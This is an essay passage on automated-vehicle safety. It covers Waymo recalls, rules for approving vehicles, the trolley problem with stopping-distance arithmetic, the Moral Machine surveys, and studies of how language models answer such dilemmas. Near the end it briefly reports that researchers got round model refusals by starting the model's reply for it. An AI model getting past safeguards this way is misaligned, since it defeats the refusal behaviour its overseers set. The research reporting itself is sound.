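Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that a correction needs testing too. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo acknowledged that some of its vehicles had stopped for a bus and then moved off while its signals were still on. Waymo had updated its whole fleet by mid-November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that a year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into the correction because most of the known incidents had happened after it.

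In one of these incidents, in Austin in January 2026, the vehicle stopped and sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). The worker answered "No", and the vehicle drove past. Five human drivers passed the same bus, so the mistake was not unique to machines. But a test of the driving software alone would have missed the worker's error, just as a test of a language model can miss a failure in the surrounding service.

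Other hazards also emerged on the road. In 2026 NHTSA announced one recall because Waymo's vehicles might drive into standing water on faster roads, and another because they might enter closed motorway construction zones at speed. On November 30, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported recalls of all 4,488 vehicles over closed motorway lanes and police hand signals. A competent reviewer could have listed floods, roadworks and police officers in an afternoon, but it is harder to show that the software handles every version of them. Waymo could at least keep vehicles away from bad weather and restrict motorway driving before it had a permanent solution.

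### What the rules require before release

The United States has no general federal approval process for automated vehicles before release. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights but not how well software drives. Tesla certified its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and began a commercial service with it in Austin on September 3, 2026. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency opened an audit that day of the data behind the certification, including Tesla's decisions that some standards didn't apply. NHTSA can investigate and demand recalls, and operators must report crashes, but all of this happens after the vehicles are on the road. States can add their own rules. California requires separate permits for testing without a driver and for public use.

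Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must authorise a vehicle before it may drive itself, and must publish the safety principles used to judge it. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads that are safer overall than they would otherwise be. A vehicle that is only safer than the average driver, when that average includes drunk drivers, would fail the first aim. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, with pilot services earlier.

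Countries that have adopted the United Nations' vehicle regulations include Britain, Germany and Japan, but not the United States. Regulation 157, from 2020, covers automated lane keeping on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. An approval authority must examine the manufacturer's safety evidence and see the system pass physical tests. When another car cuts in, the system must avoid any crash that a careful driver could avoid, defined as one who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed a draft regulation for automated driving on all kinds of roads. The draft requires a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring after release.

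## Unavoidable accidents and the trolley problem

A regulation can require an automated vehicle to avoid every crash that a careful driver could avoid, but some crashes will still happen. A pedestrian may fall into the road a few metres ahead, or an oncoming lorry may cross the centre line. If the vehicle can still steer, its software may determine who gets hurt. Philosophers used a story about a runaway tram to debate a similar choice long before automated vehicles existed.

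### Foot's tram and Millar's tunnel

The trolley problem comes from a philosophy essay, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967). The driver of a runaway tram can only choose which of two narrow tracks it takes. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone in its way. Foot assumed that the driver should steer towards the one man. She asked why a judge may not, by the same reasoning, have an innocent man executed to save five hostages, whom rioters will kill unless the judge finds a culprit for a crime.

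Foot's answer depends on the difference between negative duties (not to injure people) and positive duties (to help them). The tram driver will kill somebody on either track, so two negative duties conflict and he should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to kill one man to rescue others, and Foot thinks the duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to help.

Later philosophers changed the story. In one version, a bystander can pull a switch to divert the trolley. In another, he can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge. Nyholm and Smids (2016) report in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* that people commonly accept pulling the switch but not pushing the man. Strictly speaking, the trolley problem is the puzzle of why these judgements differ. A story of this type is called a trolley case, which is a forced choice between harming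 one party and harming another when all the outcomes are known.

Jason Millar, who taught robot ethics at Carleton University in Ottawa, posed a version of the trolley problem with an automated car in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). In his tunnel problem, the car carries one passenger along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel. A child tries to run across the road just before the entrance and trips in the middle of the lane. The car can either hit and kill the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill the passenger.

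Millar asked both what the car should do and who should decide. He compared the passenger to a patient, who may refuse chemotherapy or resuscitation even if the doctor disagrees. A very old passenger might always choose to die rather than kill a child, and a devoted animal lover might choose to hit a wall to spare a deer. Millar considered it paternalistic for designers to settle such questions for everyone, but he would consult passengers only about choices serious enough to need their consent.

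The medical comparison can justify a passenger's choice to hit the wall, but not to hit the child. A patient who refuses chemotherapy consents to risk his own life, whereas a passenger who tells the car to drive on risks the child's. Nyholm and Smids add that cars with different settings would be harder to coordinate and therefore less safe.

Manufacturers may not want to decide either. At the Paris motor show in 2016, Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes said that the company's automated cars would save the person inside first. After a public outcry, he said that reporters had taken his words out of context and that Mercedes had not decided, as Nyholm (2023) recounts in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*.

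### Conditions for a dilemma situation

A vehicle faces a real dilemma situation only if four things are true at once:

1. A collision is certain, whatever the vehicle does.
2. At least two actions remain open, and they would harm different people.
3. The vehicle can tell the possible victims apart, or at least detect that there is a person in each path.
4. It has enough time and tyre grip to carry out its choice.

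A vehicle sliding on ice may detect exactly who is standing where but be unable to avoid hitting whoever is in front of it. Another vehicle may be able to choose its path but lack the information it needs because it has mistaken a pedestrian for a plastic bag.

Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, includes certainty among the defining conditions of trolley cases, so the agent chooses between outcomes rather than risks. A real vehicle might instead have to choose between a 60% chance of injuring one person and a 30% chance of injuring another.

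The crashes in Tempe, San Francisco and Santa Monica do not appear to have been dilemmas. Uber's vehicle had room to stop for Elaine Herzberg. Cruise's vehicle could have stayed still after the collision without causing further harm. In Santa Monica, the dispute is over how fast the Waymo was going before the child appeared.

### How speed creates the choice

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 50 km/h (13.89 metres per second) when a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead. The vehicle takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is the distance it covers during the delay plus the distance it covers while braking:

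d = vt + v²/2a = 13.89 × 0.2 + 13.89² / 16 ≈ 2.78 + 12.06 ≈ 14.8 m

That is almost three metres too long. Braking starts with 9.22 metres left, so the speed at impact is

√(13.89² − 2 × 8 × 9.22) ≈ 6.7 m/s, or about 24 km/h

At 40 km/h the same vehicle would stop in about 9.9 metres, two metres short of the pedestrian, so the question of whom it should hit would not arise. The lower speed adds 18 seconds to each kilometre driven.

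The vehicle could also try to steer around the pedestrian. If it has to move 1.2 metres sideways to miss him and the tyres use all their grip for steering, the manoeuvre takes √(2 × 1.2 / 8) ≈ 0.55 seconds, plus the delay. The next table compares the two manoeuvres on the same assumptions.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to swerve | Stretch where only swerving works |
|---|---|---|---|
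| 30 km/h | 6.0 m | 6.2 m | None |
| 40 km/h | 9.9 m | 8.3 m | 1.6 m |
| 50 km/h | 14.8 m | 10.4 m | 4.4 m |
| 100 km/h | 53.8 m | 20.8 m | 33.0 m |

At 50 km/h, a choice between braking and swerving arises only if the pedestrian appears between 10.4 and 14.8 metres ahead, a stretch the vehicle covers in about a third of a second. Somebody else must also be standing where the vehicle would swerve. Below about 32 km/h there is no such stretch, because a vehicle that has room to swerve also has room to stop. These figures overstate how well a vehicle can swerve, since a real car needs time to build up sideways force.

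Swerving also makes the impact faster. Tyres can't use the same grip to both turn the car and slow it down, so the car would hit the second person at nearly 50 km/h instead of hitting the first at 24 km/h. The faster impact has about four times the energy. In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* (2019), the philosopher Rebecca Davnall concludes from the physics of braking that a car in such a situation should make its best emergency stop, and that the supposed dilemma doesn't arise.

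Her conclusion is convincing for city streets but less so for fast roads. Suppose a stranded driver steps out from behind a broken-down car, 25 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h. Braking in a straight line would reduce the impact speed only to about 77 km/h, while swerving could avoid him. If swerving would send the vehicle and its passenger through a barrier, the designers do face a difficult choice. They can make such situations rarer by having the vehicle slow down whenever it detects a stopped car.

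### The argument for using trolley cases in design

The case for letting trolley cases guide the design of automated vehicles can be set out as five claims:

1. Some collisions are unavoidable, even for a vehicle that works perfectly.
2. In some of these collisions, the vehicle can still choose between actions that harm different people.
3. The vehicle will do something, and its design determines what.
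4. Designers should therefore decide in advance, and for good reasons, what it will do.
5. Trolley cases are a good way to find those reasons, because they leave out everything else.

Some collisions are unavoidable because vehicles can't stop instantly and people change direction suddenly. It is also hard to deny that a vehicle's design determines the outcome. Hübner and White point out in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* (2018) that a vehicle will react somehow in an unavoidable accident, even if its programmers never considered one. For example, a car that always brakes in its own lane will hit whoever is in that lane if it can't stop in time. This may be a good policy, but the car's designers should be aware that they have adopted it.

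Nyholm and Smids agree with much of this. They argue that designers who refuse to plan for such crashes knowingly give up a responsibility. But they deny that the literature on the trolley problem is the best place to look for answers.

The philosopher Patrick Lin defends trolley cases on the grounds that they are meant to "simplify the issues in order to isolate and study certain variables" (quoted in Himmelreich). A philosopher who wants to know whether the number of people killed matters makes everyone on the tracks equally innocent, just as a chemist studying how heat affects a reaction keeps the pressure constant.

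### How often vehicles face such choices

Engineers have tended to dismiss the trolley problem. In Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed* (2016), Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Alphabet's X division, says that in millions of miles its cars had never had to choose between a pushchair and a grandmother. By the rule of three, three million miles without such a choice would still be compatible with a rate of one such choice every million miles.

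David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, made a stronger claim in August 2026. In Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*, he calls the choice between victims a myth. The French car site summarises his view as a claim that an automated car could not, in theory, get into a situation where it can't prevent the accident, and adds a sceptical "Really?" The scepticism is fair, because the vehicle in the braking example would have to pass every parked car at less than 20 km/h to be able to stop for somebody who steps out three metres ahead. Twohig's claim is more plausible if he means that a careful vehicle will hardly ever have to choose between victims.

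Himmelreich gives a more careful reason for thinking so. A trolley case requires an unavoidable collision and a vehicle that is still under control, and these rarely occur together. If the brakes and steering have failed, there is no choice to make. If the vehicle works and is moving slowly, there may be a choice, but the harms are unequal because hitting a wall might only bruise a passenger while hitting a pedestrian could kill them. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger too, there may be too little time or grip left for a choice. Himmelreich presents this as a worry rather than a proof, because the answer depends on engineering facts. The braking figures partly support him, since the room for choice is a few metres at most in a town, though it grows on faster roads.

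Crash data can't yet show how often automated vehicles face dilemma situations. Chen and colleagues find that the main technical failures in public American data on automated vehicles are errors in perceiving and classifying objects, which fits what happened in Tempe. But crash reports describe what a vehicle hit, not whom it could have hit instead. To count dilemmas, investigators would have to reconstruct each crash and work out which other paths were open and who was in them. Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler suggest that this could be done, although Waymo was studying a different question.

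The existing figures give a rough upper limit on how often strict trolley cases occur. In such a case, somebody is killed or seriously injured whichever way the vehicle steers, so it would be counted among the serious crashes. Waymo's vehicles had three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles. Even if all three had been trolley cases, which is very unlikely, the rate would be about one per 90 million miles. This limit does not cover milder dilemmas, in which every option would cause only minor injuries.

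Trolley cases could be very rare per mile and still happen many times a year. Freewheeling's blog post *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* credits Samuel Schwartz with a calculation that shows this. By some estimates, people drive about 12 trillion miles a year worldwide, so one trolley case every 12 billion miles would mean about 1,000 a year. At that hypothetical rate, there would be only about a 2% chance that Waymo's fleet had encountered a single case so far. An engineer who has never seen one therefore has only weak evidence that they don't happen.

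Himmelreich has doubts about trolley cases, but he rejects the objection that they are too rare to matter. Over a long enough period they will occur, and the vehicle needs some programmed response in any case. Their rarity is a better argument for spending less time on them than for ignoring them. A team has its priorities wrong if it spends a month on choosing between victims and a day on how fast its vehicles pass parked cars.

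### Learning from cases that never happen

Julian De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez would spend even less time on trolley dilemmas, which they consider too rare to guide design. They argue that a driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm, and that improvements in doing so are "utterly unlikely to come from considering trolley dilemmas". Keeling (2019) quotes this passage in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* and answers that it is like criticising a hammer for being a bad screwdriver, because nobody should expect a trolley case to improve a car's brakes or cameras.

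Keeling's main reply doesn't depend on how often the cases occur. Someone who says that automated vehicles will never face trolley cases, and that trolley cases are therefore irrelevant, is assuming that only cases vehicles will actually encounter can be relevant. Keeling rejects that assumption by comparing trolley cases to the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, R a constant and T the absolute temperature. The law describes a gas whose particles take up no space. No such gas exists, but the law predicts that one mole of gas at 0 °C and normal atmospheric pressure will fill 22.4 litres, and real nitrogen comes within about 0.1% of that.

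Keeling thinks an unrealistic case can, in the same way, reveal which features of an action matter morally. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding across the road towards a crowd on the pavement. If the automated vehicle brakes, he will slide into the crowd and people will die. If it accelerates into him, he will die, but the collision will deflect him and save the crowd. If only reducing harm matters, the vehicle must drive into him. Keeling finds that too demanding and concludes that it also matters whether the vehicle does the harm or merely allows it.

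The motorcyclist example is a good test of a rule that consists only of "minimise deaths". Anyone who still accepts the rule after considering the example at least knows what the rule implies. But the comparison with physics makes the method look more reliable than it is. Scientists can measure real nitrogen to find out when the ideal gas law fails, for example at very high pressure. Philosophers can't measure when a principle drawn from a simplified case stops working, so they have to check it against more realistic cases.

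### Uncertainty, responsibility and many decision-makers

Nyholm and Smids test the comparison on a more realistic case. A heavy truck leaves its lane and heads for an automated car with five passengers. The car can save them by swerving onto the pavement, where it will probably kill an elderly pedestrian. The choice resembles a trolley case, but they list several things the car cannot determine. The truck's load is unknown, and its driver may brake or steer back at the last moment. The passengers' chances depend on their age, their health and whether they are wearing seat belts, and the pedestrian may step aside.

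Foot had noticed the same difficulty. In real life, she wrote, the man on the track might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel and cling on while the tram passed, and the driver would not get out and kill him with a crowbar. The judge, in contrast, needs the innocent man to die. Foot set the uncertainty aside because she wanted to find out whether intention matters in itself.

Nyholm and Smids believe that reasoning about risks is different in kind from reasoning about known outcomes. They suggest that many people who would refuse to kill a pedestrian to save five passengers would accept a 1% chance of killing him to save them. Keeling replies that trolley cases help designers decide how bad each outcome is, which they must do before they take account of the probabilities.

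The 1% example is compatible with Keeling's reply. Suppose a designer considers it 20 times as bad for the car to kill a pedestrian as to let one passenger die. Swerving to save five passengers would then be wrong if it were certain to kill the pedestrian, because 20 is more than 5. But a 1% chance of killing him counts for only 0.2, so the car may swerve, as it could at any chance below 25%. This reasoning works only for people willing to multiply moral weights by probabilities. It also leaves open how to share risks fairly among road users, a question that doesn't arise in cases with certain outcomes.

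The second difference Nyholm and Smids identify is responsibility. They cite the philosopher Allen Wood's complaint that trolley cases ignore how the danger arose. In real life, companies and regulators are supposed to keep trams safe, and a bystander who interfered with the switch could face criminal charges. Nyholm also recounts that the novelist Dorothy Allison, when given a similar puzzle about whom to rescue with a single lifeboat, refused to choose and asked why nobody had provided more lifeboats. In the braking example, she would ask why the vehicle was travelling at 50 km/h beside people who might step into the road.

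The usual trolley cases also leave out fault. According to Nyholm, the philosophers Frances Kamm and Antti Kauppinen both point out that the people in these cases are equally innocent, while a reckless road user who creates a danger may have to bear more of the risk. A philosopher can add fault to a case, for instance by making Keeling's motorcyclist a street racer, so the objection counts against applying the standard cases directly but not against using invented cases.

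Finally, Nyholm and Smids object that the tram driver decides alone and in a moment, knowing only a few facts. Designers, lawyers, regulators and ordinary citizens can take months over a rule for automated vehicles, consider anything they think relevant and revise the rule later. They also have to agree on it. Germany's ethics commission is a better model of this process than the tram driver. Himmelreich likewise thinks that using trolley cases means looking for a moral answer where society needs a political one. A member of such a commission may be sure that her own answer to the tunnel problem is right and still vote for a rule that others can accept.

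Himmelreich adds that trolley cases suit software that follows principles written by engineers. If engineers train the software on examples instead, the code may contain no rule about whom to hit. Reviewers can still find out what the vehicle would do by running the case in a simulator.

### Ordinary driving

Attention to trolley cases may itself do some harm. A contributor to Robohub complained that journalists, regulators and academics asked him "who to kill" more than any other question, and that an influential working group briefly listed the trolley problem among the most significant barriers to full automation. Roff (2018), writing for the Brookings Institution, argues that many other design choices matter far more morally, and that the focus on the trolley problem keeps experts from seeing them.

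Himmelreich wants reviewers to look at everyday situations, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing with a poor view or turning across oncoming traffic. A vehicle that slows down more at the crossing protects pedestrians but delays everyone behind it, and every copy of the software will make the same trade-off. In an essay republished by Smithsonian magazine, Himmelreich calls extreme situations a distraction from these questions. Lin defends trolley cases but also takes everyday driving seriously. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of his view, deciding how hard to brake, how much distance to keep and how to pass a cyclist is also a moral choice about other people's risk.

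Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked 18 experts from universities and industry about a case in which an automated vehicle, taking a passenger to an important meeting, comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid overtaking, but the opposite lane is empty. The experts consistently put safety first and were somewhat flexible about the traffic rule. The researchers recruited many of the experts through their own contacts and referrals, so the interviews are better evidence of which reasons matter to experts than of how common each opinion is.

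Nobody is likely to die in the cyclist case, but vehicles will face it every day, and handling it badly could endanger many cyclists or make drivers hate automated vehicles. Himmelreich is right that reviewers should spend most of their time on such situations.

### Testing principles and testing driving

A trolley case is useful when somebody proposes a general principle for a vehicle and reviewers want to know what it commits them to:

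| Proposed principle | Test case | What the principle requires |
|---|---|---|
| Cause as few deaths as possible | The skidding motorcyclist | Drive into him |
| Always protect the passenger | The tunnel, with five children in the road | Kill all five |
| Never swerve if this puts someone else at risk | Five people ahead, one to the side | Stay in lane and hit the five |

None of these results refutes a principle on its own. In *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Lawlor (2022) defends a rule against swerving even if one should divert the trolley. He appeals to the moral and legal responsibilities of the people involved, which the trolley problem leaves out.

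The cases can also help distinguish situations that look alike. The tram will kill somebody on either track, so Foot's driver may choose the track with fewer people. In the truck case, the truck would kill the passengers, and the car would kill someone only if it swerved. If Foot is right about the two kinds of duty, a designer can't justify swerving into the pedestrian just by citing the tram case, even though the choice in both cases is between five deaths and one.

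A trolley case can't determine how a vehicle should drive, because it begins after the important decisions about speed, distance from parked cars and when to brake. Reviewers also shouldn't use a set of such cases as a test the software has to pass, since a vehicle could make the choice its designers intended in every case and still drive too fast past a school. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* calls using dilemmas this way a misapplication of thought experiments with potentially catastrophic consequences, though it allows that they have other, proper uses in machine ethics.

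By 2023 Nyholm had come to a similar position. He still rejected a close analogy between trolleys and cars, but he recommended the comparison as one method among several, partly because listing the differences shows what matters on real roads. A review team could accordingly spend an afternoon discussing the motorcyclist and tunnel cases before it writes down the vehicle's priorities, then spend weeks working on speeds, distances and blocked views.

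## What people and language models say the vehicle should do

The members of a review team may disagree about the tunnel case. Since 2015, researchers have put similar cases to millions of people, and more recently to language models, which a team might be tempted to consult instead.

### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online surveys of US residents. Most of the scenarios involved a car that could save pedestrians only by killing its own passenger. Respondents rated likelihood and agreement on scales that run up to 100.

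| Survey | Participants | What they considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Killing one passenger or ten pedestrians | 76% thought sacrificing the passenger more moral |
| 2 | 451 | Saving between 1 and 100 pedestrians | 23% approved of the sacrifice to save one; approval rose with the number |
| 3 | 259 | Buying a car, with a relative riding along | Median likelihood 19 if it minimises deaths, 50 if it protects its passengers |
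| 4 | 267 | Dividing 100 points among types of software | Sacrificing the passenger to save ten: median 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for their own |
| 5 | 376 | A law requiring the sacrifice | Average agreement below 50 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | Buying a car under such a law | Median likelihood 21, against 59 without the law |

Participants in the third survey still leaned towards calling the sacrifice moral when they imagined a relative in the car, but they didn't want to own a car that would make it.

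Bonnefon and his colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which each person gains by doing something that leaves everyone worse off if they all do it. Suppose a town has 100,000 residents with one car each, and ten crashes a year in which a car must kill either its passenger or ten pedestrians. If every car sacrifices its passenger, ten people die each year and each resident's annual risk is 1 in 10,000. If every car protects its passenger, 100 people die and the risk is 1 in 1,000. But an owner who switches to a protective car will no longer be sacrificed by it, and the added risk falls almost entirely on other people. Every owner has the same reason to switch, and if they all do, everyone's risk rises tenfold.

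A government can sometimes solve such a problem by making everyone cooperate, as it does by requiring vaccinations for schoolchildren. But Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a law requiring the sacrifice could cost more lives than it saves if it discourages people from buying automated vehicles. A rough calculation supports them. Suppose automated vehicles halve the American road death rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles, and one must choose between a passenger and ten pedestrians every 12 billion miles, the hypothetical rate for trolley cases mentioned earlier. Over 12 billion miles, better driving saves 66 lives and the law saves nine more. If the law leads more than 12% of buyers to keep driving themselves, it costs more lives than it saves.

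The surveys can't show how many people would refuse to buy the vehicles. Participants were paid 25 cents to answer questions about a product that nobody could buy, and the researchers didn't expect attitudes to stay fixed. Robotaxis also change the problem, because a passenger who hails one doesn't choose its software.

### The Moral Machine

In June 2016 the same three researchers and several colleagues opened the Moral Machine, a website where visitors click on the outcome they prefer in an unavoidable accident. In one scenario, a car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy inside. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories.

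Each session had 13 scenarios. One was entirely random, and the other 12 tested gender, age, fitness, social status, the number of victims, and people versus pets, with two scenarios for each. The website also varied at random which group would survive if the car did nothing, whether the potential victims were pedestrians or passengers, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This gave about 26 million possible scenarios.

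The random variation allows researchers to isolate one attribute. Suppose a visitor cares only about the law and always spares whoever is crossing legally. The young group crosses legally about as often as the old group, so over many scenarios this visitor spares each of them about half the time, and the measured effect of age is zero. If young people survive more often than old people across all the combinations, age itself must be influencing the choices. The measure is called the average marginal component effect:

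effect of age = P(young spared) − P(old spared) ≈ 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49

However, an effect of zero could mean either that nobody cares about the attribute or that half the visitors always favour one side and half always favour the other.

Visitors most strongly preferred sparing people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured pedestrians who obeyed the law, people of higher status, fit people and women. Their weakest preferences were for letting the car stay on course and for sparing pedestrians over passengers. Of the individual characters, they most favoured sparing a baby in a pushchair, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman.

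Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They described each country by its nine effects and grouped the most similar ones step by step, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and its respondents had weaker preferences for sparing the young and people of higher status. Both preferences were stronger in the Southern cluster, which consists of Latin America, France and some countries with French influence. Respondents there also favoured women and fit people more, and had a weaker preference for sparing people over pets.

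The clusters differ mainly in how strong these preferences are. The published comparison scales each country's distance from the average by the typical variation between countries, which can make a small difference look large. But some differences would matter to a manufacturer. For example, people in countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who cross illegally, so a manufacturer that followed local opinion would have to program its cars to treat jaywalkers differently in different countries.

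### Who answered, and what a car can detect

The visitors chose to take part, and they don't represent their countries. Of those who gave their details, only 27% were women, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. A huge sample doesn't correct this, because the small standard errors (0.0008 for the effect of age) measure only chance variation, not the difference between people who play such games and people who don't. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the population, nearly all the effects kept their direction and order. This is reassuring about the skew in gender, age, income and education, but reweighting can't correct for an interest in driverless cars.

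The scenarios also gave the car information it wouldn't have. Awad and his colleagues admit that they assumed perfect recognition of every character and complete certainty about who would die, both of which are technologically unrealistic. A camera may distinguish a child from an adult by height, but it can't identify a man in jeans as a doctor or the woman next to him as homeless. Engineers therefore couldn't build the preference about social status into a car.

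The most serious objection is that what people prefer is not necessarily right. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, the transport researcher Noah Goodall notes that the public recommended some unethical choices, such as saving dogs before criminals. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, the psychologists Bigman and Gray (2020) imagine a similar experiment that makes people choose between Black and white victims. The results might reveal racial bias, but nobody would conclude that cars should act on it.

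Awad and his colleagues argue that ethicists' work would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to use the vehicles, but they don't claim that governments should follow the results. If a government gives children no special protection, as the German ban on choosing victims by personal features implies, they expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child. That risk is a good reason to find out what the public thinks and to prepare an explanation, but it doesn't make the preference for children right. Deciding which popular preferences a vehicle may act on still requires argument.

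### When equal treatment is an option

The Moral Machine didn't let visitors say that a trait should make no difference. Bigman and Gray tested whether this mattered, with 2,352 participants from the United States and Britain. One group had to choose between, for instance, a car that kills men to save women and one that does the opposite. The other group could also choose to treat men and women equally. In the first group, 87.7% saved the women, but in the second, 97.9% chose equal treatment.

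In their reply, Awad and his colleagues objected that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. They suggested that fewer people would choose the third option if it were described, just as accurately, as "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people." Bigman and Gray had partly addressed this in a second study, of 843 Americans, in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender, fitness and status.

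Awad and his colleagues also had unpublished data. After the 13 scenarios, visitors could set a slider for each preference, with equal treatment at the midpoint. The table compares the two methods:

| Trait | Bigman and Gray: share choosing equal treatment | Moral Machine sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.6% (second wording) | Equal treatment most common |
| Fitness | 88.8% (second wording) | Equal treatment most common |
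| Social status | 84.7% (second wording) | Equal treatment most common |
| Age | About 80% (first wording) | Most favoured the young |
| Obeying the law | Less than 47% (second wording) | Most favoured the law-abiding |

The slider data come from 585,531 people, but each slider started at a position estimated from the person's earlier choices, which may have influenced where they left it. Still, the two methods agree on gender, fitness and status. Most people don't want a car to consider these traits, and the preference for sparing high-status people in the original experiment seems to be a bias that visitors would reject. The methods disagree about age, so a government that cites public opinion in favour of saving children first should say how the pollsters phrased the question.

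In Bigman and Gray's first study, equal treatment was the most popular answer for every preference except sparing more people. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considers who they are.

### How closely language models match people

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, put thousands of Moral Machine scenarios, written out as text, to 75 versions of language models. He calculated the same nine effects for each model and measured its distance from people's answers:

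D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

Here m is the model's effect and h is the human effect. Larger models were closer to people. The distance was about 21% smaller for a model with ten times as many weights, so halving it would take a model roughly 1,000 times as large. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, especially among small models.

Takemoto treats a smaller distance as better moral judgement, which is a mistake. Suppose a model agrees with people exactly on five attributes but ignores age, gender, fitness and status, as the German commission would want. The human effects for these four are roughly 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the model's distance is

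√(0.5² + 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.6

That is no better than the closest of the 52 models in an earlier study, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024). Training a model to reduce the distance further would teach it to discriminate.

Ahmad and Takemoto also found that many models exaggerated people's preferences. Humans chose to spare people over pets about 80% of the time (an effect of about 0.6), while GPT-4 did so more than 95% of the time (above 0.9). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls such preferences almost deterministic. This exaggeration makes a language model a poor substitute for an opinion poll, because the minority view nearly disappears. It isn't necessarily a fault in a decision rule, since a car that always saved the larger group would be better than one that did so in only 80% of identical crashes.

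### Answers that change with the wording

Language models often answer the same case differently, which they would not do if they followed a stable rule. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) tested four OpenAI models on the original trolley problem, not on car crashes. When Himmelreich named the trolley problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o answered yes 14% of the time and usually refused or gave no clear answer. When he described the situation instead, it answered yes every time. Nine days before the 14% result, GPT-4o had answered yes to the identical question 30% of the time. Himmelreich suspects that a change in the software around the model caused the difference. Reviewers of Grok would also have had to look for this kind of change.

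Telling a model what role to play can affect its answers even more. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, told three models to answer as, for example, a woman, a very religious person or a conservative. GPT-4o's answers as a conservative and as a progressive differed much more than those of real conservatives and progressives, who had given similar answers on the Moral Machine. Its preference for people of higher status reversed when it answered as a progressive. A single sentence in a system prompt could therefore change which victim a model selects.

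Models' answers also vary with the language of the question. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, tested 19 models in 107 languages and found that most agreed poorly with people. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models that agreed most with people, gave more weight to animals' lives in Georgian and Filipino than in English. Unlike the chatbots that overlooked an insult in Persian, the models were not consistently worse in less common languages. The researchers used Google Translate, so some of the variation may come from the translations.

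Jin and colleagues also tested two Llama models on five paraphrases of each question. At least four of the five answers agreed in 75.9% of cases, compared with the 37.5% expected from random answers. In the remaining quarter or so, the answers split three to two.

A model's preference can reverse from one version to the next. Ahmad and Takemoto found that early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers over pedestrians with an effect of 0.7, and that a later version favoured pedestrians just as strongly. In scenarios where the model had to choose between the two groups, it would have gone from saving the pedestrians 15% of the time to saving them 85% of the time.

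Some answers also depend on how researchers get around refusals. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models often refused at first to engage with such dilemmas. Jin and colleagues avoided many refusals by starting the model's reply for it, with words to the effect that the car should save one of the two groups. A model that would normally decline may then state a preference that ordinary users never see.

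### Whether explanations predict other answers

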